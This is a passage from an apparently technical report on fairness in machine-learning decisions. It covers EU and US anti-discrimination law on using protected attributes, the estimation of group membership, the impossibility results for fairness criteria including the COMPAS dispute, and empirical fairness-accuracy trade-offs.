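6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The first and last conditions determine what the strict-necessity test requires in practice. A developer can easily argue that synthetic records don't show how a model treats real applicants of different ethnic origins, but will find it harder to justify collecting everyone's ethnicity if a sample would be enough to measure the gap between groups.

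The conditions suit training-only use of A well, because the developer can delete the group records once the model is trained and tested. A system that takes ethnicity as an input, or applies a separate threshold to each ethnic group, needs the ethnicity of every new person. Collecting it continually is hard to reconcile with deletion, and with a permission that covers only finding and correcting bias. Deletion also complicates monitoring, because a developer who wants to check the model a year later has to collect the data again. Read literally, the fourth condition stops the developer from sharing the records with an outside auditor, who would have to send test code to the developer and receive only the totals.

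Developers can use the permission long before the high-risk requirements apply. These start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Arguments for and against Article 4a

According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, bias can also arise from a deployer's actions and in systems that are not high-risk. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could shut some groups out of public services. Deployers also have a statistical reason to run their own tests, because their applicants may differ from the people in the provider's data. A model with equal error rates across groups in the provider's tests can therefore have unequal ones in use.

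The EU's data protection authorities supported the wider exception in principle but objected to parts of the Commission's draft. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that uncorrected bias may pose a wider risk than the processing needed to correct it. They asked that the processing be strictly necessary, rather than only "necessary" as in the draft. Outside high-risk systems, they wanted to limit the exception to sufficiently serious harms and asked for examples. They also found it unclear whether the draft created a duty to correct bias.

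The final text meets most of these objections. It requires strict necessity throughout, lists the relevant harms, gives the permit example and rules out a new duty. It sets no separate threshold for how serious a harm must be.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the final text too. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), written with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, it makes three main objections. Pseudonymization offers weak protection, because AI tools can re-identify people in detailed datasets. Systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements, so regulators will find it harder to detect misuse. And the exception may make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, especially if the EU adopts further exceptions it is considering.

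The second objection is the most convincing. The provider of a low-risk system decides for itself that processing is strictly necessary. Data protection authorities can demand its records, but they first have to know there is something to examine. The first objection is weaker against Article 4a as a whole, which also requires access controls and deletion. The third is a prediction that nobody can yet test. But refusing the exception would leave many ethnic gaps unmeasured.

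### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim. According to *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, a 2012 manual from the US consumer finance regulator, a lender commits disparate treatment when it treats an applicant differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact arises when a neutral policy harms a protected group, unless the policy meets a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by less harmful means. For example, a lender that refuses all home loans below $100,000 applies the same rule to everyone but may reject far more Black applicants than white ones.

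The two doctrines can conflict. To avoid disparate impact, a developer has to measure outcomes by group and look for a model with smaller gaps between groups. But using the group records to build that model may lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

| Use of A | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute as input, or a threshold for each group | Generally unlawful for race and sex in lending and hiring | May shrink the gap, but that is no general defense |
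| Training-only use | Unsettled | One way to find a less harmful model |
| Testing | Generally lawful if the data were lawfully obtained | Needed to find the gap |

In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and a few other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through rules called Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a variable, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants, but it may not use any of the other characteristics. A lender therefore cannot set a separate threshold for each race or sex, as the most accurate rule from the previous section would require. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 likewise forbids employers to adjust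 test scores or set different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Training-only use is harder to classify. The finished model applies one formula to everyone, so a person's recorded race doesn't affect the decision about them. Supporters can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. The Court added that employers may consider in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity, and choosing a training objective resembles designing a test. Opponents can respond that the objective refers to race explicitly, and that Lipton and colleagues showed the resulting model can infer a person's group from proxies.

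Lenders usually may not ask applicants about sensitive attributes, except in mortgage lending, where they must collect some of this information for monitoring. When the Federal Reserve Board revised Regulation B in 2003, it kept a general ban on asking about or recording these attributes, with an exception for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance. A lender may not consider information collected under that exception when it evaluates creditworthiness, so using the data to measure a gap between groups is much safer legally than using them to train the scoring model.

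### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B recognized disparate impact from 1977, under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. A neutral criterion violates it only if the criterion is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

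The word "advantaging" matters for training-only use because an objective that penalizes the gap between Black and white approval rates is meant to change who gets credit. An opponent could argue that the features whose weights the objective changed are now intentional proxies. The lender could reply that it chose between neutral models and intended to disadvantage nobody. The opponent has some support in the CFPB's stated concern that fear of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they develop policies, which the CFPB regards as contrary to ECOA's purpose. But that concern is part of the rationale for the rule, and the amended text does not mention training objectives.

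The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the effects of an action, but ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics and contains no such language. Opponents answer that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test for credit. They add that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replies that this provision may refer to degrees of intent. Two federal appeals courts have held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, although the CFPB objects that they did not analyze the statute's text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

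Intentional discrimination is still illegal, whether a lender uses race itself or a deliberate proxy. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, explains that disparate-impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home. State law may also allow them for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law can apply to disparate impact, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. A national lender therefore still has legal reasons to test its models.

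The rule also narrows one lawful way to use the attribute openly, the special-purpose credit program. ECOA allows these programs, which lend to people whom a lender's usual standards would exclude. For-profit lenders could previously restrict such a program to, say, Black borrowers or women, but they may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility.

Group data on small-business loans will become scarcer too. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of May 2026 excluded several kinds of loan from mandatory reporting and dropped detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity. Gaps between, for example, Chinese and Vietnamese business owners will be harder to see in the remaining records.

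On 27 May 2026, four organizations sued to overturn the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as two nonprofits (the Alliance and Rise Economy) and two companies that analyze lending for discrimination (BLDS and SolasAI). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and the blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court. The rule applies to lenders until a court sets it aside. But a borrower could still ask a court to recognize disparate impact under ECOA itself, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended the requirement that judges defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

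### Estimating a person's group

A lender that may not ask for race often estimates it from name and address. The best-known American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 and the CFPB later used in its own fair-lending work. It combines census figures on the racial makeup of surnames and neighborhoods. For surname s, neighborhood z and group g,

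P(g | s, z) = P(g | s) P(z | g) / Σₕ P(h | s) P(z | h)

where the sum covers all groups h. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. The person lives in a neighborhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in 10,000 white Americans. The two products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.6/2.2, or 27%. The formula assumes that within a racial group, surname and neighborhood are unrelated.

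A developer who knows the true group of some people can instead train a classifier on their records and use it to predict everyone else's group. Either method will mislabel some people, and the effect on the measured gap between groups depends on who they are.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants. It approves 700 in group 1 and 500 in group 2, a gap of 20 percentage points. The estimate of group membership wrongly places 200 members of each group in the other.

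| Labels | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Estimated, errors at random | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Estimated, errors linked to address | 78% | 42% | 36 points |

In the second row, the mislabelled people are typical of their true groups. The people labelled group 1 are 800 true members with 560 approvals and 200 members of group 2 with 100 approvals, which makes 66%. In general, random errors shrink the gap by a fixed factor:

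measured gap = (p − q) × true gap

In this formula, p is the share of people labelled group 1 who truly belong to it, and q is the share of people labelled group 2 who truly belong to group 1. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the factor p − q is 0.6, so dividing the measured gap of 12 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 20.

In the third row, the mislabelled members of group 2 live in richer areas where most people belong to group 1, and the lender approves 80% of them. The mislabelled members of group 1 live in poorer areas, and the lender approves 40% of them. The number of wrong labels is the same, but they now make the gap look larger than it is. Dividing by 0.6 would increase the error, giving a gap of 60 points.

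Analysts can count each person fractionally instead of assigning them to one group, so the person in the surname example counts as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows that this gives the right approval rates if approval is unrelated to race among people with the same surname and address. If the lender approves Black applicants less often than white neighbors with the same surname, fractional counting understates the gap.

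The safest check is to ask a random sample of people for their group and compare their answers with the estimates, though a small sample measures gaps imprecisely. The comparison has to include decisions as well as labels, because the same share of wrong labels can lead to the result in either of the last two rows.

### Training with unreliable labels

If errors in the group labels are random, enforcing equal selection rates on the estimated groups also equalizes them in the true groups, because the measured gap is a fixed multiple of the true one. If the errors are linked to the model's features, equal rates in the estimated groups no longer guarantee equal rates in the true groups. In the example, a model could approve all 200 mislabelled members of group 2 and none of the 200 mislabelled members of group 1. If it also approved 300 of the correctly labelled people in group 1 and 500 of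 those in group 2, both estimated groups would have an approval rate of 50%, but the true rates would be 30% for group 1 and 70% for group 2.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows that a group's true selection rate can differ from its measured rate by at most γ, the total variation distance between the true group and its estimated version. This distance is the share of one group's distribution that would have to change to match the other. If the estimated groups are the right size, γ is no larger than the share of the group's members who are mislabelled. In this example that share is 20%, so approval rates of 30% and 70% are the worst case.

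Their first method protects against all the possibilities at once:

1. Estimate γ for each group, for example from a sample with both true and estimated labels.
2. Consider every distribution of records within distance γ of the estimated group. If γ is right, the true group is one of them.
3. Train the model to make as few errors as possible while meeting the fairness limit for every one of those distributions.

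The training algorithm has two competing parts. One reweights the records in each group, within the distance γ, to make the unfairness as large as possible. The other adjusts the model to reduce both its errors and a penalty for that unfairness.

This protection can severely limit which rules a developer may use. Suppose a developer wants every group's selection rate to be no more than 10 points below the overall rate. If γ is 5% for every group, each estimated group's rate may be at most 5 points below the overall rate, which is still achievable. If γ is 20%, each estimated group's rate must be at least 10 points above the overall rate, which is impossible because the overall rate is the average of the groups' rates. The only rules left are those that select at most 10% of all applicants, since no group can then fall more than 10 points below the overall rate, and the rule that selects everybody.

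The paper's second method reduces this drawback by estimating how often each estimated label corresponds to each true group, and protecting only against distributions consistent with those frequencies. In experiments on income and credit data with artificial label errors, both methods kept closer to the fairness limits on the true groups than a model trained on the estimated labels alone, but made more prediction errors. Both methods depend on the sample used to measure the label errors. If that sample comes from a different population, γ may be too small, in which case the guarantee fails.

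Later work extends the idea to calibration. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, bound the error in a true group's scores using only an estimated group and the accuracy of the estimate. For the average error, the argument is short. Let f be the score, G be 1 for members of the true group and 0 for others, and Ĝ be the estimated version. Then

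|E[G(Y − f)]| ≤ |E[Ĝ(Y − f)]| + min(e, √(e × MSE))

where e is the share of people whose label is wrong and MSE is the model's mean squared error. The last term is there because G and Ĝ differ for only a share e of people, and no score is wrong by more than 1. Developers can reduce the first term on the right by recalibrating the model on the estimated groups, and the second by improving the labels or the model. If the first term is zero and 1% of labels are wrong, the average score of a group that makes up 20% of the population can be off by at most 0.01/0.2, or 5 percentage points. With 10% of labels wrong, the bound can be as high as 50 points, which is useless in practice.

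### Training without any labels

Some methods use no group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose toy problem appeared in the first section, train a model to perform well on every sufficiently large group of people. In the simplest version, the developer chooses a minimum group size, such as 20% of the population, and minimizes the average loss of the 20% of people with the highest losses. That average is an upper bound on the average loss of any group of that size or larger, including groups the developer never thought of. But the bound is loose. If the model is wrong about 10% of people, a group that makes up 20% of the population could contain all of them and have an error rate of 50%. The method also doesn't equalize selection rates or true positive rates, and it can give too much weight to records with incorrectly recorded outcomes, which tend to have high losses. To find out whether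 it has helped a particular ethnic group, the developer still needs to know who belongs to that group.

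## Choosing which differences between groups to remove

Removing one difference between groups usually leaves another. When base rates differ, a useful model that makes any false positives cannot have both equalized odds and predictive parity, so the developer has to choose. The choice depends mainly on which errors do the most harm and whether the recorded outcomes are equally reliable in every group. The loss of accuracy varies widely. A study of four public programs found almost none, but one way of removing a difference in the two-group example from the first section increases errors by half.

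### Why the criteria conflict

A group of n people with base rate p contains pn positives and (1 − p)n negatives. If TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates, the model gives a positive label to pn × TPR of the positives and (1 − p)n × FPR of the negatives. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive labels that are correct. The ratio of wrong to correct positive labels is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

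(1 − p) FPR / (p TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for FPR gives the identity with which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the conflict:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are the same for both, and each group's FPR is proportional to p/(1 − p). If the base rates differ, the FPRs must differ too, unless both are zero. In the two-group example, the base rates of 48% and 24% give odds of 0.92 and 0.32, so any rule with equal PPV and equal TPR has an FPR 2.9 times as high in group 1 as in group 2.

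For yes-or-no labels, a model that makes no false positives is an exception to this result, even if it misses some positives. Accounts of the result often name only equal base rates and perfect prediction as exceptions.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The share of a group that the model labels positive is

p TPR + (1 − p) FPR = FPR + p (TPR − FPR)

If a model's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are each equal across groups, but the groups' base rates differ, the share of people predicted positive can match across groups only when TPR = FPR. In that case, the predictions carry no information about the outcome. A model can satisfy both demographic parity (equal shares predicted positive) and equal opportunity (equal TPR), but then the fraction of positive predictions that are correct in each group is proportional to that group's base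 rate.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica studied the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk, and called the score biased. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. The figures in the first section, which include false positive rates of 42.3% for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants, support both claims.

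Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a score with the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, mainly because the true positive rate was also higher for Black defendants.

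Chouldechova's identity leaves a choice between unequal true positive rates, unequal false positive rates and unequal PPV. Holding PPV at 59.1% and lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would mean failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She suggests that giving up equal PPV (predictive parity) may be better in some cases, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

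She also calculated what unequal error rates do to people. Suppose a high-risk label moves a sentence from the minimum to the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between the groups by

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If the range is 12 months, the rates above mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve 2.4 months longer on average. Criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

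### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

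All three can hold only if the features predict every outcome with certainty or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs only one equation per group. Calibration makes the sum of a group's scores equal to its number of positives, so the group's average score is p. Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives. Then

(1 − p) x + p y = p

For each value of p, this is a straight line in x and y. The lines for two different base rates cross only at x = 0, y = 1, where prediction is perfect. In the two-group example, positives have an average score of 0.75 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2, while negatives average 0.23 and 0.16. So positives in group 2 look less qualified than equally deserving people in group 1, even though every score is calibrated.

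*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines how much of equalized odds a developer can keep alongside calibration. For scores, it defines the false negative rate as the average of 1 − score among positives, and the false positive rate as the average score among negatives. Calibrated scores can equalize one of these rates, or one weighted sum of them, across groups. When base rates differ, calibrated scores can equalize two different weighted sums only if they predict every outcome perfectly.

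Their method makes the better-served group's scores less informative. For a random fraction α of that group, it replaces the person's score with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration, and the right α makes the chosen rates equal. In the two-group example, the false negative rates for scores are 0.25 and 0.50. Giving everyone in group 1 the score 0.48 would raise its rate to 0.52, so

α = (0.50 − 0.25) / (0.52 − 0.25) = 0.93

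The developer would have to discard the individual scores of 93% of group 1. The gap in false positive rates would also grow from 7 to 30 points.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated solution does better unless the scores for the worse-served group improve. Even this solution is impossible on the COMPAS data, because matching the false positive rates would require scores for white defendants that are less informative than giving them all the same score. Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most applications.

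### Repairing the two-group example

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model makes 320 errors among 2,000 people. The table compares four repairs, with values for group 1 before the slash and group 2 after it.

| Rule | Labelled positive | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive labels that are correct | Errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40% / 10% | 75% / 37.5% | 7.7% / 1.3% | 90% / 90% | 160 / 160 | 320 |
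| Cheapest equal opportunity | 37.8% / 30% | 70.8% / 70.8% | 7.3% / 17.1% | 90% / 56.7% | 178 / 200 | 378 |
| Raise group 2 to 75% | 40% / 40% | 75% / 75% | 7.7% / 28.9% | 90% / 45% | 160 / 280 | 440 |
| Lower group 1 to 37.5% | 20% / 10% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 90% / 90% | 320 / 160 | 480 |
| Most accurate equalized odds | 42.9% / 30% | 70.8% / 70.8% | 17.1% / 17.1% | 79.3% / 56.7% | 229 / 200 | 429 |

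Accepting someone at 0.4 adds only 0.2 errors on average, while rejecting someone at 0.9 or accepting someone at 0.1 adds 0.8. The way to reach equal opportunity with the fewest added errors is therefore to accept all 200 people at 0.4 in group 2 and then reject about 22 randomly chosen people at 0.9 in group 1. The first step raises group 2's true positive rate to 70.8% and adds 40 errors. The second lowers group 1's rate to the same level and adds about 18 more.

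A developer who doesn't want to take positive labels away from group 1 can instead close the remaining four-point gap by giving them to 100 people in group 2 with a score of 0.1. This adds 80 errors but achieves demographic parity, with 40% of each group labeled positive. No rule with demographic parity makes fewer than 440 errors. Fewer than half of group 2's positive labels are then correct, which matters much more if the label leads to a loan the person can't repay than if it leads to an invitation to a free course.

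Lowering group 1 to 37.5% preserves predictive parity but helps nobody in group 2, so it is a clear case of levelling down.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and group 2's less informative scores limit which pairs of rates are possible. The best available pair comes from accepting everyone in group 2 who scores 0.4 or above. Group 1's scores allow better rates than these, so the developer has to make decisions about group 1 worse on purpose. One way is to accept a random 84% of the people in group 1 who score 0.9 and a random 46% of those who score 0.4. About 63 people with the highest score then lose a positive label, 92 people with a lower score gain one, and errors rise in both groups.

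This ranking of the repairs assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. If a false negative is four times as harmful as a false positive, the total harm is 1,130 units without a repair, 1,008 with the equal opportunity repair that makes the fewest errors, and 980 with the one that raises group 2's true positive rate to 75%. But a threshold of 0.3 for everyone reduces the harm to 730 and narrows the gap in true positive rates from 37.5 points to 21, without using A. Developers should therefore set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is before they measure how a fairness repair changes the total harm.

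### What each criterion assumes

| Criterion | Harm it limits | What it assumes about recorded outcomes | Settings that favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | One group gets less of a benefit or more of a burden | Nothing, because it ignores them | Job advertising, hiring and admissions, above all where past discrimination shaped the records |
| Equal opportunity | The model misses people who qualify or need help | Recorded positives are typical of all true positives in their group | Tutoring, outreach and other benefits |
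| Equal false positive rates | The model wrongly penalizes people | Recorded negatives are truly negative | Detention and fraud investigations |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error | Both of the above | Diagnosis, where misses and false alarms both do harm |
| Predictive parity or calibration within groups | A label or score means different things in different groups | Positives are recorded equally completely in every group | Risk scores that a doctor or judge interprets |

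The distinction between benefits and penalties comes from *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020). When a program can help only some of the people who need it, equal opportunity means that people in need have the same chance of getting help in every group. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

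Errors in the recorded outcomes affect the criteria differently. Suppose the records wrongly list a random fifth of group 1's positives as negatives. The measured true positive rate is still correct, because the positives still on record are typical of all positives. But when the model correctly labels one of the missing people positive, that counts as a false positive. The measured PPV falls from 90% to 72%, and the measured false positive rate rises from 7.7% to 18.2%. This is a serious concern for crime data, since Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, comparing false positive rates or PPV between the groups can mislead. If police are also more likely to catch offenders with high scores, the measured true positive rate is wrong too.

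The argument for calibration is that people should be able to read a score the same way for every group. If a score of 0.6 means a 70% risk in one group and 50% in another, a judge has a reason to consider race when reading it. But calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants only by the default rate in their ZIP code. If Black and white neighbors default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the bank can use them to reject reliable Black borrowers who live in high-default areas.

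### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to equalizing error rates in general. They argue that if preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people, a judge should detain everyone whose risk exceeds 25%. This rule treats people with equal risk equally, but error rates will still differ between groups because they depend on how many people in each group are far above or below the threshold. Fairness concerns people at the margin of the decision, but error rates average over everyone else too, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

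In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offense. If 25% is the right risk threshold for detention, the best way to equalize false positive rates is to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper assigns these the other way round, but its explanation only makes sense with this assignment.) Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk doesn't justify it and release some Black defendants whose risk does. Most violent crime happens between people who know each other, so the victims of those released would mostly live in Black communities. Both groups could be better off with a single threshold.

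A false positive rate can also fall without making anyone better off. Suppose courts detain 400 of 1,000 people who would not reoffend, a rate of 40%. If police begin arresting another 600 people who would not reoffend for minor drug offenses, and courts release all of them, the rate drops to 25%.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) gives the objection some support. In simulated data, group-fairness constraints increased classification errors and departures from the ideal single-threshold decisions. In one case, a constraint meant to equalize the share of wrong positive labels raised that share in both groups. The simulations show that such harm is possible, but they don't measure how common it is.

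Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds, argue that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that false positive rates can differ even when the information is equally good. In Broward County, for example, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They show that a developer could equalize the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUC for that group fell to 0.57.

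Their answer is convincing for that dataset, but not for every gap. In the two-group example, the AUC is 0.88 in group 1 and 0.80 in group 2, so the scores distinguish positives from negatives less well in group 2. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to check the AUC and calibration in each group, and to look for better features if either is poor.

Another reply is that the single threshold is only as good as its assumptions. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept several of the difficulties:

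- Arrest records may overstate the risk of one group, so that equal scores don't mean equal risk.
- Detention may do more damage in one community than in another, which would justify different thresholds.
- A decision may affect people other than the person it concerns. Lending to a poorer group may improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a diverse class may benefit all its students.

They believe that solving these problems requires measuring better and weighing the trade-offs explicitly, and that equal error rates would be the right answer only by coincidence.

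Part of the disagreement is also moral, and data can't settle it. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, a wrong label harms people who would not have reoffended, even though the court used the same threshold for everyone. Someone who gives this harm special weight can want to equalize it across groups even if doing so lowers average welfare. The objection from risk distributions is strongest when the outcome data are reliable and each group bears the consequences of decisions about its own members, as in many kinds of medical screening. It is weaker when an institution distributes scarce opportunities using records shaped by past discrimination.

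### How large the conflict is in practice

Rodolfa and colleagues measured the cost of equal opportunity in four settings where an organization could help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 pupils most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador
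- advice for 1,000 school fundraising projects on the website DonorsChoose

Without adjustment, the models selected a much larger share of the positives in one group than in another. In Johnson County, for example, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers calculated how many places each group would have needed in one period to equalize these rates, then used those numbers for the next period. The disparities shrank substantially in all four settings. The share of selected cases that were truly positive changed by less than one percentage point in each setting.

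Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that precision fell only slightly because the lists were short. A short list has a high cut-off score, and many of the people just above and just below it are truly positive. Suppose a program gives 50 of its 500 places to different people, and those who lose a place have a 45% risk while those who gain one have a 40% risk. The program reaches 2.5 fewer people in need on average, which lowers precision by only half a percentage point. The researchers expect larger losses when lists are longer or when the features predict much less well for one group. The second condition holds in the two-group example, where the scores are much less informative for group 2 and the most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity lowers accuracy from 84% to 81%.

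Results from experiments on standard datasets vary more. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a penalty on unfairness cut the error-rate gap on COMPAS data from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, well within the random variation between runs. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that halving the gap in selection rates on the Adult income data reduced accuracy by about 2%. On COMPAS, some of its solutions reduced the gap by up to a third with almost no loss of accuracy, but others lost nearly a third of the accuracy for small gains in fairness. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

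*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found a trade-off on all four datasets it tested, and it was larger when the original model was further from the fairness target. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), fairness constraints changed accuracy on five datasets by at most 0.06. *FAIRPLAI* describes this as stable, but a loss of six percentage points would increase errors by more than a third for a model with 84% accuracy.

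A constraint can also fail to improve fairness. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted decision thresholds for models in eight evaluations, from lending to education. The adjustment reduced the disparity in nine of 14 cases where selection rates originally differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in three of four cases where they differed by less than five. All five failures among the cases with large gaps disappeared when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the thresholds on data the model had not seen in training, so much of the problem was statistical noise. Four cases with small gaps are too few to establish a general rule, but developers should check whether a small gap is larger than chance would produce before trying to correct it.

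The conflict between criteria is also smaller if approximate equality is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that nearly meeting all their conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but this leaves open how near is near enough in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied tolerances such as five percentage points. For true positive rates, false positive rates and accuracy, the calculation is simple. Let d be the difference in base rates and γ the largest gap allowed in each measure. The condition is roughly

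|FNR − FPR| ≤ 2γ/d

where FNR = 1 − TPR. With γ = 0.05 and d = 0.2, the false negative and false positive rates may differ by up to 50 points, which allows 75% of all possible pairs of rates. But most of those pairs are no use to a developer, because they describe poor models or require better predictions than the features allow.

Replacing accuracy with PPV brings back the conflict over COMPAS. Bell and colleagues tested this version on real data by searching for a set of people whose selection would satisfy the limits on all three measures without lowering PPV. They found such a set at every list size when predicting employment, with groups defined by race or sex, but found none at any size for results in a Ukrainian exam in German, where base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. Because the search used the true outcomes, it doesn't show that a model could find such a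 set. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) make this criticism in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, and their own method for approximately meeting several criteria loses some accuracy.

In the two-group example, lowering group 1's true positive rate to 37.5% equalizes true positive rates and PPV and leaves false positive rates only 2.5 points apart, so it meets equalized odds and predictive parity within a tolerance of five points. But this repair also produces the most errors, and negatives in group 1 are still 2.9 times as likely to be mislabeled as negatives in the other group. When rates are low, developers should check the ratio between them as well as the difference.

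All these trade-offs apply when the available information is fixed. Better information can improve both accuracy and fairness, as *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found for American property taxes. Local officials estimate each home's value from a few features, and the estimates tend toward the average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. The researchers built models for individual counties from a dataset of 26 million sales. Adding features made most models more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness here means equal treatment of cheap and expensive homes, but adding census data also reduced disparities linked to a neighborhood's racial makeup and income.

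The same can happen in the two-group example. Suppose a new feature splits the 200 people in group 2 who had a 40% chance of being positive into 80 with a 90% chance and 120 with a chance of about 7%. If the threshold stays at 0.5, group 2's true positive rate rises from 37.5% to 67.5%, and total errors fall from 320 to 256. The gap in true positive rates shrinks to 7.5 points, and nobody in group 1 loses a positive label.

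## Equalising error rates during and after training

A developer who has chosen a criterion can build it into the training objective, or train the model as usual and then give each group its own threshold. A widely used training method, Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method, enforces the criterion through a series of ordinary training runs with different weights on the records. Thresholds are simpler, and in a comparison of 11,000 models no training method beat them. But they require each person's group at prediction time, and many lenders and employers are not allowed to use that information.

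### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues first write the criterion as limits on averages. If a positive label counts as 1 and a negative label as 0, a group's selection rate is the average label of its members. Suppose the selection rates of two equally large groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Each rate must then be within 5 points of the overall rate, which gives four constraints:

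- group 1's rate − overall rate ≤ 0.05
- overall rate − group 1's rate ≤ 0.05
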